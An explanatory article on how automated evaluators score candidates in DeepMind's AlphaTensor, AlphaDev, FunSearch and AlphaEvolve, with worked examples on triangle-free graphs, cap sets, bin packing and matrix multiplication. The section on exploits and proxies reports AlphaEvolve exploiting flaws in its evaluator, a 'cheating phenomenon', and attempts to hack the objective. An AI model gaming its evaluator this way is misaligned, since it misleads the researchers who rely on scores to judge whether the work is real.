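# Scientific discoveries scored by automated evaluators, from AlphaTensor and FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

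## What is an automated evaluator, and how does a search use one?

An automated evaluator is code that takes a proposed solution to a problem and returns one or more numbers measuring how good it is. Because no person has to judge the results, a search can test thousands or millions of solutions. One program proposes them, the evaluator scores them, and the search builds its next proposals from those that scored best. Between 2022 and 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published four systems that work this way. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, AlphaDev for faster sorting routines, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve for programs that solve problems in mathematics and computing.

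The method relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but the completed grid takes a minute to check. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe many problems in the mathematical sciences as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve", and they designed FunSearch for such problems.

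A candidate is whatever the evaluator scores, such as a set of points, a multiplication scheme, a program or a crystal structure. The evaluator returns a number, the score, which the search tries to raise. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, in which the user writes a function *h* that maps a solution to a set of numbers and the search tries to maximize them. When a smaller value is better, as with running time, the search tries to maximize its negative.

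### A graph on five vertices

A small problem contains all of these parts. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Three vertices form a triangle if an edge joins each pair. The task is to find a graph on five vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles.

The evaluator first checks each of the ten groups of three vertices in the five-vertex graph and rejects the graph if any group forms a triangle. Otherwise, it counts the edges and returns that number as the score. Novikov and colleagues use this form of evaluator as their mathematical example.

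With the vertices numbered 1 to 5, the 5-cycle joins 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. It has no triangle, and it scores 5. Another graph joins both 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 5, and scores 6. It has no triangle either, because every edge joins an even number to an odd one, and any three vertices include two that are both even or both odd. The graph with all ten possible edges would have the highest count, but the evaluator rejects it because it contains triangles.

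The simplest search, hill climbing, starts from some graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score goes up. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) begins its explanation of AlphaEvolve with this method. Hill climbing can get stuck even on five vertices. Each of the five edges missing from the 5-cycle would create a triangle, and removing an edge lowers the score, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there with a score of 5. To reach a better graph, the search has to accept a worse one first. It can do this in three changes: removing the edge between 5 and 1 (score 4), joining 1 to 4 (score 5), and joining 2 to 5 (score 6).

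Evolutionary search is one way around this difficulty. It keeps a population of candidates, alters some of the better ones, scores the altered versions and adds them to the population. Because the candidates differ, the search can continue from others when one stops leading to improvements.

The candidate can also be a program that builds the graph. For the five-vertex task, the program needs only one line of code, which joins every odd-numbered vertex to every even-numbered one. The evaluator runs the program and scores the resulting graph. The same line works for any number of vertices, whereas a list of edges describes only one graph. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both search among programs. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this helps because many well-structured mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the many irregular graphs on which hill climbing gets stuck may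 not.

### What a score of 6 proves

Anyone can check the score of 6 by hand, regardless of how the search found the graph. The graph has six edges and no triangle, so the largest possible number of edges is at least 6. Mathematicians call an explicit object like this graph a construction.

The maximum could still be higher than 6, because the evaluator checked only the graphs that the search proposed, and the search may have missed one with seven edges. The result is a one-sided bound, which limits an unknown quantity from one direction only. A construction gives a lower bound when the aim is to make something large, and an upper bound when the aim is to make it small. For example, a scheme that multiplies two matrices with 23 multiplications proves that 23 are enough, but it doesn't settle whether 22 would be.

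The other side needs an argument about all possible graphs, and in this case a short one exists. Gobej (2025), in *A Note on Turán Numbers and the Erdős-Stone-Simonovits Theorem*, gives a version that runs as follows, with one step spelled out:

1. Take a triangle-free graph. Let A be a largest set of vertices with no edges among them, and let B be all the other vertices.
2. Every edge has at least one end in B, since no edge lies inside A. Adding up the number of neighbours of each vertex in B therefore counts every edge at least once.
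3. The neighbours of any vertex have no edges among them, because such an edge would complete a triangle. So no vertex has more neighbours than A has members.
4. The number of edges is therefore at most the size of A times the size of B. Five vertices split into two groups give a product of at most 2 × 3 = 6.

This is the five-vertex case of Mantel's theorem, which limits a triangle-free graph on *n* vertices to *n*²/4 edges. The textbook *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives a different proof of the theorem and notes that the odd-and-even graph reaches this limit, rounded down to a whole number.

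Checking every candidate can sometimes take the place of an argument. Five vertices have ten possible edges, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible graphs, and a computer could score them all in an instant. With 50 vertices, the number of possible graphs has 369 digits, and scoring them all is no longer feasible. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaDev, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) searched exhaustively on the smallest of their problems and proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. The search covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with rules for skipping hopeless cases. They found the approach infeasible for four or more numbers.

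Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve in the same terms. They tested it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for upper or lower bounds on some quantity. In many cases it could address only one of the two, because it searches for good examples. A good example can establish a bound on one side, but the opposite bound must hold for every possible example.

### The four systems

The four systems differ mainly in how they generate candidates. For AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, the researchers turned the problem into a single-player game in which each move adds a step to the candidate and the score is the reward. A neural network helps choose the moves and is trained by reinforcement learning on finished games to favour moves that earned more reward. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, adapted the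 method for AlphaTensor from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had mastered chess and Go.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use evolutionary search, with a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) writing the altered programs. FunSearch's model stays fixed throughout the search and does not learn from the scores, but the stock of programs it receives as examples improves. Much of what such a model writes is wrong, and the evaluator keeps the errors from accumulating. FunSearch, for example, discards any program that runs too long, uses too much memory or produces invalid output.

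| System | Published | Candidate | Search method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | October 2022 | A scheme for multiplying matrices | Reinforcement learning in a one-player game | Minus 1 for each multiplication used; in some runs, also minus the running time on a particular chip |
| AlphaDev | June 2023 | A program in assembly language, the low-level instructions of a processor | Reinforcement learning in a one-player game | Correct output on test inputs, combined with program length or measured running time |
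| FunSearch | December 2023 | A short Python function inside a fixed program | Evolutionary search with a language model | One number from the user's evaluator, such as the size of the set that the program builds |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | A program of up to hundreds of lines, in any language | Evolutionary search with several language models | One or more numbers from the user's evaluator |

The more computing time each evaluation takes, the fewer candidates a search can test. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, so its evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples, so its evaluations can take hours on many machines.

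Researchers were searching for programs by score long before language models existed. In genetic programming, they evolve a population of programs by randomly altering and recombining them. They have to design the permitted alterations by hand for each kind of problem, which is work the language model now does. Code superoptimisation, which goes back to the 1980s, starts from a working program and searches for a faster or shorter one that does the same job.

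### Four kinds of evaluator

How much a high score is worth depends on what the evaluator did to arrive at it.

An exact check determines whether a candidate has the required property, with no sampling and no rounding error. The five-vertex evaluator and AlphaTensor's evaluator are both exact checks. A matrix multiplication scheme is correct exactly when its terms add up to a certain fixed array of numbers. AlphaTensor's game subtracts the terms from this array one at a time, and if only zeros remain, the scheme is guaranteed to work for all matrices of that size. AlphaEvolve's search for such schemes works with decimal numbers, so its evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number, which removes any numerical error from the test. An exact check can still go wrong if the code tests a slightly different property from the one its author had in mind.

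A measurement records something that happens on a real machine, most often how long a program takes to run. Timings vary from run to run because other work on the computer interferes. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore timed each sorting program many times on separate machines and took the fifth percentile, a value near the fast end, assuming that most interference slows a program down. The result may hold only for the hardware and inputs tested. Fawzi and colleagues tuned multiplication schemes for two different chips and found that a scheme tuned for one did less well on the other.

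A simulation predicts what a candidate would do in a setting too costly or risky to experiment on. When Google's engineers wanted a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, they scored AlphaEvolve's candidates in a simulator that used historical records of workloads and capacity. A simulation gives misleading scores when it leaves out something that matters in the real system.

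A statistical estimate is a candidate's average score on a sample of cases, used as a guide to how it would do on the rest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues scored rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, on a collection of generated examples. A search that tries a great many rules may find one that suits the accidents of the sample but does worse on other cases. The standard precaution is to test the result afterwards on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the search, to check whether the gain is real. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested their rules on separate benchmark collections, some with far more items than the examples used in the search.

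Many evaluators combine several of these. AlphaDev's reward includes both a test of correctness and a measure of speed, and we can be fully confident that a program is correct but much less confident that it is fast. Only the exact check can prove a theorem, while the other three provide evidence that is stronger the more closely the test conditions match those in which people will use the result.

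### Exploits and proxies

A search raises the score in any way it can, and it has no access to what the evaluator's designer intended. An exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of a fault in the evaluator, without doing what the designer intended. In the five-vertex problem, for example, suppose the code counts the entries in a list of edges without checking for repeats. A candidate that lists each of the six edges twice would then score 12.

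A less obvious fault can arise when the evaluator penalizes triangles instead of rejecting graphs that contain them. Researchers often use penalties so that the search can pass through slightly flawed graphs on its way to sound ones. Suppose each triangle subtracts 0.4 points, and add an edge between vertices 1 and 3 to the best graph, which has six edges. The new edge creates two triangles, one with vertex 2 and one with vertex 4, so the score is 7 − 0.8 = 6.2, and the invalid graph outscores the correct answer, which scores 6. With a penalty of 0.6 points per triangle, the invalid graph would score only 5.8.

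Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function never falling below zero, at only a limited number of points. A function can pass at every point tested and still fall below zero between them.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that researchers score in place of what they actually want. An evaluator can measure a proxy correctly even if the proxy doesn't track the goal. Mankowitz and colleagues wanted fast sorting programs, but they scored programs by counting instructions because this is much quicker and less noisy than timing. For programs that run the same instructions in the same order every time, length closely tracked running time, so shorter programs were faster. When they timed programs with branches, where the next instruction depends on the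 data, they found that length and speed were no longer well correlated, and they switched to scoring measured running time. Repairing the code would not have helped, since it was already counting instructions correctly.

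## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets, and what did its evaluator check?

FunSearch's best-known results are about cap sets. A cap set, or cap, is a set of points with no three on a line, where each point has *n* coordinates and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three distinct points are on a line if their entries in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when those entries are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*. In the card game Set, each card is a point in four dimensions, and players look for these lines.

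### Four points in two dimensions

In two dimensions there are nine points, which form a three-by-three grid. Write 01 for the point with coordinates 0 and 1, and take the set 00, 01, 10, 11. There are four ways to choose three of these points:

- 00 + 01 + 10 = 11
- 00 + 01 + 11 = 12
- 00 + 10 + 11 = 21
- 01 + 10 + 11 = 22

None of the sums is 00, so the set is a cap.

No cap in the grid has five points. Each of the three rows is a line, so a row can hold at most two cap points, and five would have to split as two, two and one. Let P be the point alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, and each of the other eight points is on exactly one of them. P's row has no other cap point, so the remaining four cap points are on the other three lines, and at least one of these lines must hold two of them. That line would then have three cap points, including P.

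In any dimension, the points that use only 0s and 1s form a cap, because three such entries can't all be different. The largest cap in dimension n therefore has at least 2ⁿ points, or 256 in dimension 8. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6 (Grace and Voloch, *Algebraic capsets*, 2026). Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that the search space contains about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

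### The skeleton and the priority function

The researchers wrote most of the cap-building program themselves and kept it fixed. They call this part the skeleton. It relies on one short function, named "priority", which takes a point and returns a number, and the language model rewrites only this function. The skeleton then works greedily:

1. It computes the priority of every point.
2. It adds the point with the highest priority to the cap. If several points tie, it takes the first in dictionary order.
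3. For each point already in the cap, it works out the third point on the line through that point and the new one, and rules it out.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no points are left, and the score is the size of the cap.

The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every point. In two dimensions, the skeleton then adds 00 and 01 and rules out 02. It adds 10, which rules out 20 and 22, and then 11, which rules out 12 and 21. This gives the four-point cap above. In higher dimensions, the same function produces the cap of all points with only 0s and 1s, so in dimension 8 the search started with 256 points. The best known cap at the time had 496.

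Step 3, the evaluator's check, is exact. It uses whole-number arithmetic, and the skeleton can't put all three points of a line into the set, whatever priorities the function returns. A bad function therefore gives a small cap, but still a valid one. The skeleton also doesn't rule out any large caps. Given a function that returns 1 for the points of a cap and 0 for all others, it would rebuild that cap, possibly with extra points. This leaves little room for exploits on the cap set problem, although Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, mentioned attempts to hack the objective in remarks to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

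### One round of the search

FunSearch stores its programs in ten separate populations, called islands. In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks an island at random and chooses two of its programs, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts the two programs into a prompt, the weaker one first, under the names "priority_v0" and "priority_v1". The prompt ends with the header of an empty function, "priority_v2", and the language model, Google's code model Codey, fills it in.
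3. An evaluator runs the new function with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. It discards functions that crash, exceed the limits or simply call one of the earlier versions.
4. The functions that pass go into the same island, together with their scores.

To choose a program in step 1, FunSearch groups the programs that earned identical scores on all test inputs. It picks group *i*, which has score *sᵢ*, with probability proportional to exp(*sᵢ*/*T*). The temperature *T* starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island collects 30,000 programs, then returns to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a group whose caps have one more point is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to be picked.

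Because FunSearch so strongly prefers the highest-scoring programs, an island can easily get stuck on one family of programs, much as hill climbing got stuck on the 5-cycle. FunSearch guards against this by keeping several islands. Every four hours, it empties the five whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

A typical experiment used 15 copies of the language model and about 150 evaluators running in parallel. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that generating two million programs with StarCoder, an open model, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

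### The 512-point cap

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points. Only 4 of 140 runs (about 3%) reached that size. The low success rate affects how much computation the search needs, but not the lower bound.

The researchers used the winning program to work out a description of the set. It contains 128 points with no zeros, 256 with exactly four non-zero coordinates and 128 with exactly five. The program compares coordinates in mirrored positions, and this explains which of the 256 possible points without zeros are in the set. They are the ones whose coordinates match in at least two of three mirrored pairs.

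Nobody has shown that 512 is the maximum. A simple upper bound is 9 × 112 = 1,008, because fixing two coordinates divides the eight-dimensional space into nine six-dimensional slices, and a cap set in six dimensions has at most 112 points. The 136 runs that fell short of 512 give no evidence about whether 513 is possible. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the FunSearch paper doesn't address whether the system could survey the whole space of priority programs.

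### Admissible sets and the growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap grows with the dimension than about its size in any one dimension. They define the growth rate as the limit, as *n* increases, of the *n*th root of the largest cap's size in *n* dimensions. If you append the coordinates of every point in one cap to those of every point in another, you get a cap whose dimension is the sum of the two. A cap with *c*ⁿ points in *n* dimensions therefore guarantees caps of roughly *c*ᵐ points in every large dimension *m*.

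The 512-point cap does not improve the lower bound on this quantity, because its eighth root is about 2.181, less than the sixth root of 112, which is about 2.196. Better bounds come from combining many products of small caps, and an admissible set specifies how to combine them. It is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2. All the vectors have the same number *w* of non-zero entries, but no two have them in the same set of positions. Each entry selects one of three small caps for one block of coordinates, each vector gives the product of the caps it selects, and the large cap is the union of these products.

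For example, if the entry 0 stands for the set {0} and the entry 1 for the set {1, 2}, the product for the vector 10 contains the points 10 and 20, and the product for 01 contains 01 and 02. Together, these points make another four-point cap in the grid. When there are three or more vectors, any three must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and one non-zero number. This condition prevents lines from running across different products.

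Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had used this method to show that the growth rate is at least 2.218. He found admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. FunSearch used the greedy approach again, but replaced the rule against lines with the rules for admissible sets. It found an admissible set of 792 vectors, the most possible for vectors of length 12 with seven non-zero entries each. This set raised the bound to 2.2184.

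The program that built this set treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. The researchers found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space small enough to try longer vectors. At length 15, FunSearch found a complete set of 3,003 vectors, which gave a bound of 2.2195. At length 24, it found 237,984 of a possible 346,104 vectors, which gave a bound of 2.2202.

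These searches were far more reliable than the direct search in dimension 8. All 15 runs, five at each length, beat Tyrrell's bound. Progress was quick at first and then slow. In the best run at length 15, the starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the complete set. The shortfall dropped to 468 after 840 calls to the language model and to 75 after 88,548. Completing the set took 1,732,100 calls in total.

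### Why search for programs?

The set of 237,984 vectors contains more than five million numbers, but a program with about 20 lines of code generates it. Editing one line of a priority function rearranges the whole set and often preserves its regularities, whereas changing a single point of a large cap usually puts three points on a line or leaves the size unchanged.

Alhussein Fawzi, one of FunSearch's developers, told the computer scientist Ernest Davis that the team first tried reinforcement learning on the constructions themselves, but that it didn't scale to large problems. Davis (2024) quotes the exchange in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch.

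Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch succeeds because it favours solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis objects that this can't be the explanation. A program that tries every possible set and keeps the largest cap set would take about 40 lines and give the true maximum in every dimension. If only length mattered, FunSearch should have produced that program, but it would run far longer than the 30-second limit allows. At most, then, FunSearch favours programs that are both short and fast.

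Some evidence supports this weaker claim. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets at length 12 have the rotational symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. A preference for short programs would produce this result, because a symmetric set takes less code to describe, but the evidence comes from only three runs.

### The bounds in late 2026

Later work has beaten FunSearch's record for the growth rate several times. X-evolve, an AI-assisted search, found longer admissible vectors and reached 2.2203. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) credits the mathematician Eric Naslund with 2.2208, and Naslund later announced 2.22175.

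The largest step came in November 2026, when Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that the growth rate exceeds 2.2292. Earlier constructions needed building blocks that were themselves caps. Lu uses seven-dimensional blocks that contain lines, and marks their points so that any three that sum to zero must have identical markings. A cap then fills the coordinates that remain open, which rules out the line. The proof ends with a finite computation that compares whole numbers exactly.

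The best upper bound on the growth rate is still about 2.755, proved in a 2017 paper by Dion Gijswijt and Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch. FunSearch raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202, closing about 0.4% of the gap between the two bounds. Lu's bound brings the total to about 2%.

Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that for every cap, some cap in a higher dimension gives a better growth rate. So taking products of a finite cap found by search can't give the exact growth rate, however high the cap scores. The guaranteed gain is tiny, and for the bound of 2.2203 it would first show up in the 452nd decimal place.

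### Bin packing

The researchers also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, where each item must go into a bin as it arrives, before the sizes of later items are known. The evolved function scores every bin for the current item, and the skeleton puts the item into the highest-scoring bin. The search started from best fit, a standard rule that chooses the bin with the least space left. The other baseline was first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room.

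The team evolved one rule on 20 generated lists of 120 items each. Item sizes were drawn evenly from 20 to 100, and each bin had a capacity of 150. They used 20 more lists of 250 items each to choose the best version, then tested it on four public benchmark collections, OR1 to OR4. They evolved a separate rule for sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve similar to the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling workloads. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which might not be achievable even when all the items are known in advance.

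| Test set | Lists | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

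The rule for the OR collections can avoid leaving a gap that no later item could fill. Suppose an item would leave a gap of 19 in one bin and 22 in another. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, where the gap will stay empty because the smallest items have size 20. The evolved rule scores the first bin 0.98 and the second 0.99, so it puts the item in the second bin and leaves a gap that a later item could use. It scores the tighter fit higher only when the remaining gap is very small.

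These percentages are estimates from sampled lists, unlike the size of the 512-point cap, and the 0.03% comes from a single list of 100,000 items. Ten runs of the search on Weibull data produced rules that averaged 0.44% on the lists of 10,000 items. That is somewhat worse than the 0.32% in the table, but all of the rules beat both baselines.

The gains also appeared on held-out lists, so they aren't an accident of the training examples, but the item sizes in those lists followed the same distributions as in training. If items of size 5 were common, a gap of 19 would no longer be wasted, and the evolved rule might lose its advantage. Davis adds that he couldn't determine whether first fit and best fit were the strongest rules available for comparison.

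### Davis's criticism and a version for mathematicians

Davis's main complaint was that press coverage had credited the language model with mathematical ability that FunSearch doesn't use. The prompt contains two priority functions and the start of another, with no explanation of the greedy procedure or the scoring. He argued that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to apply it given this prompt. This seems right, although the model probably saw the name of the problem, since the skeleton opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets" and the prompt follows the skeleton closely. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model makes little use of context, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

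Davis also doubted that the method would spread. The FunSearch paper reported on four problems but did not say how many others the team had tried, and he considered FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics.

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) describe a version of FunSearch they built for working mathematicians. Using it doesn't require machine learning expertise or a large computer. The user edits a short piece of Python code and chooses a language model from one of many commercial providers. The researchers tested it on three problems and found that it worked in a variety of combinatorial and number-theoretic settings. In some cases, it produced programs that also worked beyond the problem used in the search.

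In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis counted two new classes of problems among these. He took them, along with the longer list of problems AlphaEvolve had solved by then, as a clear answer to his question of whether the approach would work elsewhere. Ellenberg told him that making FunSearch usable for mathematicians had still taken "some serious work", most of it by Kit Fraser-Taliente.

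## What did AlphaTensor's reward measure, and what became of its matrix multiplication schemes?

AlphaTensor's reward counted the multiplications in a procedure for multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. DeepMind published AlphaTensor a year before FunSearch, whose score counted the points in a set. Ordinarily, to get the entry in row *i* and column *j* of a product, you multiply each number in row *i* of the first matrix by the matching number in column *j* of the second, then add the results. For two 2×2 matrices, each of the four entries needs two multiplications, for a total of 8. For two *n*×*n* matrices, this method needs *n*³.

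### Strassen's seven products

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that 7 multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his method. Here a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the first matrix, and b₁₂ is the same entry of the second:

- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
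- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the result:

- c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂
- c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆
- c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

For example, p₁ + p₂ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry.

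When the entries are single numbers, Strassen's method takes 25 operations instead of 12, because it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs 4. But its formulas always keep factors from the first matrix to the left of factors from the second, so they still hold when a₁₁, a₁₂ and the rest are square blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so the method saves work on large matrices. If you cut each matrix into four blocks and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way, Strassen's method needs fewer operations from size 16×16 upwards.

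You can use the method again on the blocks. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two such matrices takes 7 block products with 7 multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. Every further doubling of the size multiplies the count by 7, so the number of multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. In general, a scheme that multiplies *m*×*m* matrices with *r* multiplications gives the exponent log*ₘ* *r*. A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications would give log₄ 48, or about 2.792.

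Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that researchers work on small matrices because people can hardly picture the best algorithm for a 100×100 matrix, and a fast algorithm for small matrices also gives one for large ones.

### The array behind the exact check

A three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, specifies what a correct scheme must compute. For 2×2 matrices, the array has one cell for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry from the result, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. Eight cells hold a 1, because the product of their two input entries is one of the terms added to give their result entry, and the other 56 hold a 0.

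Each multiplication in a scheme has an array of the same shape as the target. Strassen's p₁ multiplies a₁₁ by b₁₂ − b₂₂ and contributes to c₁₂ and c₂₂, so its array has four non-zero cells. One of them, the 1 for a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, is also in the target. Other products have to cancel the remaining three, as p₂ cancels a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₂. The scheme is correct for all matrices exactly when its seven arrays add up to the target.

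For 4×4 matrices, the target has 4,096 cells, 64 of which hold a 1, and a computer can compare them all instantly. A formula can also be checked exactly in other ways. A user on the Zulip chat for Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, expanded AlphaEvolve's 4×4 formula with computer algebra and found that it matched the standard product.

### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi and colleagues designed a game in which each move subtracts the array of one multiplication from the target, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A move on the 4×4 problem consists of 48 coefficients, 16 for each of the two input matrices and 16 for the result. The researchers limited each coefficient to a whole number from −2 to 2, which still allows 5⁴⁸ moves, or about 3.6 × 10³³.

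The player lost one point for each move. If it ran out of moves before clearing the array, it lost further points according to an estimate of how many multiplications the remainder would need. The total reward for a finished scheme was therefore minus its rank, the number of multiplications it uses.

Wins are rare in a game this large, so the researchers trained the network on extra examples as well as its own games. They made each example by adding up randomly chosen products to form an array, so they already knew a solution.

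Schemes of the same rank received the same reward, even though they may need different numbers of additions, move different amounts of data between memory and processor, or accumulate different rounding errors. They may also work in different number systems, which mattered for AlphaTensor's best-known result.

### 47 multiplications, modulo 2

AlphaTensor found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For this search, the researchers required each cell to match the target only in being odd or even. Some cells may therefore hold 2 where they should hold 0, so the scheme gives wrong answers in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor didn't beat 49 for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, but it did reduce the count for some other sizes, such as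 from 80 to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix.

For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a scheme with 95. Neither scheme improves the growth rate for large matrices. Their exponents are 2.836 and 2.829, and a 5×5 scheme needs 91 multiplications or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent.

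According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because its developers could not extend it to problems other than matrix multiplication.

### Running time as a reward

In the runs that also rewarded speed, Fawzi and colleagues timed each finished scheme on 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. One set of runs used an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU), and another used a TPU, a chip Google designed for machine learning.

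At this size, the best schemes were 8.5% faster than the standard method on the GPU and 10.3% faster on the TPU, and both beat two rounds of Strassen's method. A scheme with 49 block products does 23% less multiplication than one with 64, but extra additions and memory traffic used up more than half of that saving.

The measured time includes these costs, but only for the chip it was measured on. When the researchers ran each scheme on the other scheme's chip, it was still faster than the standard method, but by a smaller margin.

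### AlphaEvolve's 48 over the complex numbers

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the best known schemes for 14 sizes of matrix. AlphaEvolve had evolved a program that searched for schemes, and one scheme that the program found multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. This scheme uses complex numbers, which have the form *x* + *y*i, where i² = −1.

Davis objected that this makes the scheme less useful for matrices of real numbers, which are more common in applications. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the scheme needs 50 real multiplications if only one of its 48 products is complex and 144 if all of them are, compared with 49 for Strassen's.

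Applied recursively, the 48-multiplication scheme eventually needs fewer multiplications than one with 49, because 48ⁿ shrinks relative to 49ⁿ as n grows. But if every product is complex, a factor of 3 outweighs this advantage until the 54th level of recursion, which would require matrices with more than 10³² rows.

In June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas and colleagues removed the objection by finding a scheme that also takes 48 multiplications but uses only rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions). It works in any number system where you can divide by 2. That excludes arithmetic modulo 2, the only setting where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme applies.

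They didn't need a new search. Take three invertible matrices U, V and W, and note that

(U A V⁻¹)(V B W⁻¹) = U (A B) W⁻¹

because the V⁻¹ and V in the middle cancel. So you can apply a scheme to the two matrices in brackets and then strip U and W⁻¹ from the result. Working these changes into the scheme's coefficients gives a new scheme for A times B with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues show that a simple choice of U puts complex numbers into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need them. They then looked for matrices that would do the reverse to AlphaEvolve's scheme, and found them. The same approach worked on its scheme with 63 multiplications for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, where the previous record was 66.

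### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so each operation can introduce a small rounding error. Fast schemes add and subtract entries before multiplying them, which can magnify these errors. An error bound is a limit on the total error, and it grows as a power of the matrix size.

In March 2026, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic posted a more accurate version of the 48-multiplication scheme. They again changed the coefficients with matrices like U, V and W, this time choosing the matrices to limit the growth of errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* compares the new version with Strassen's scheme.

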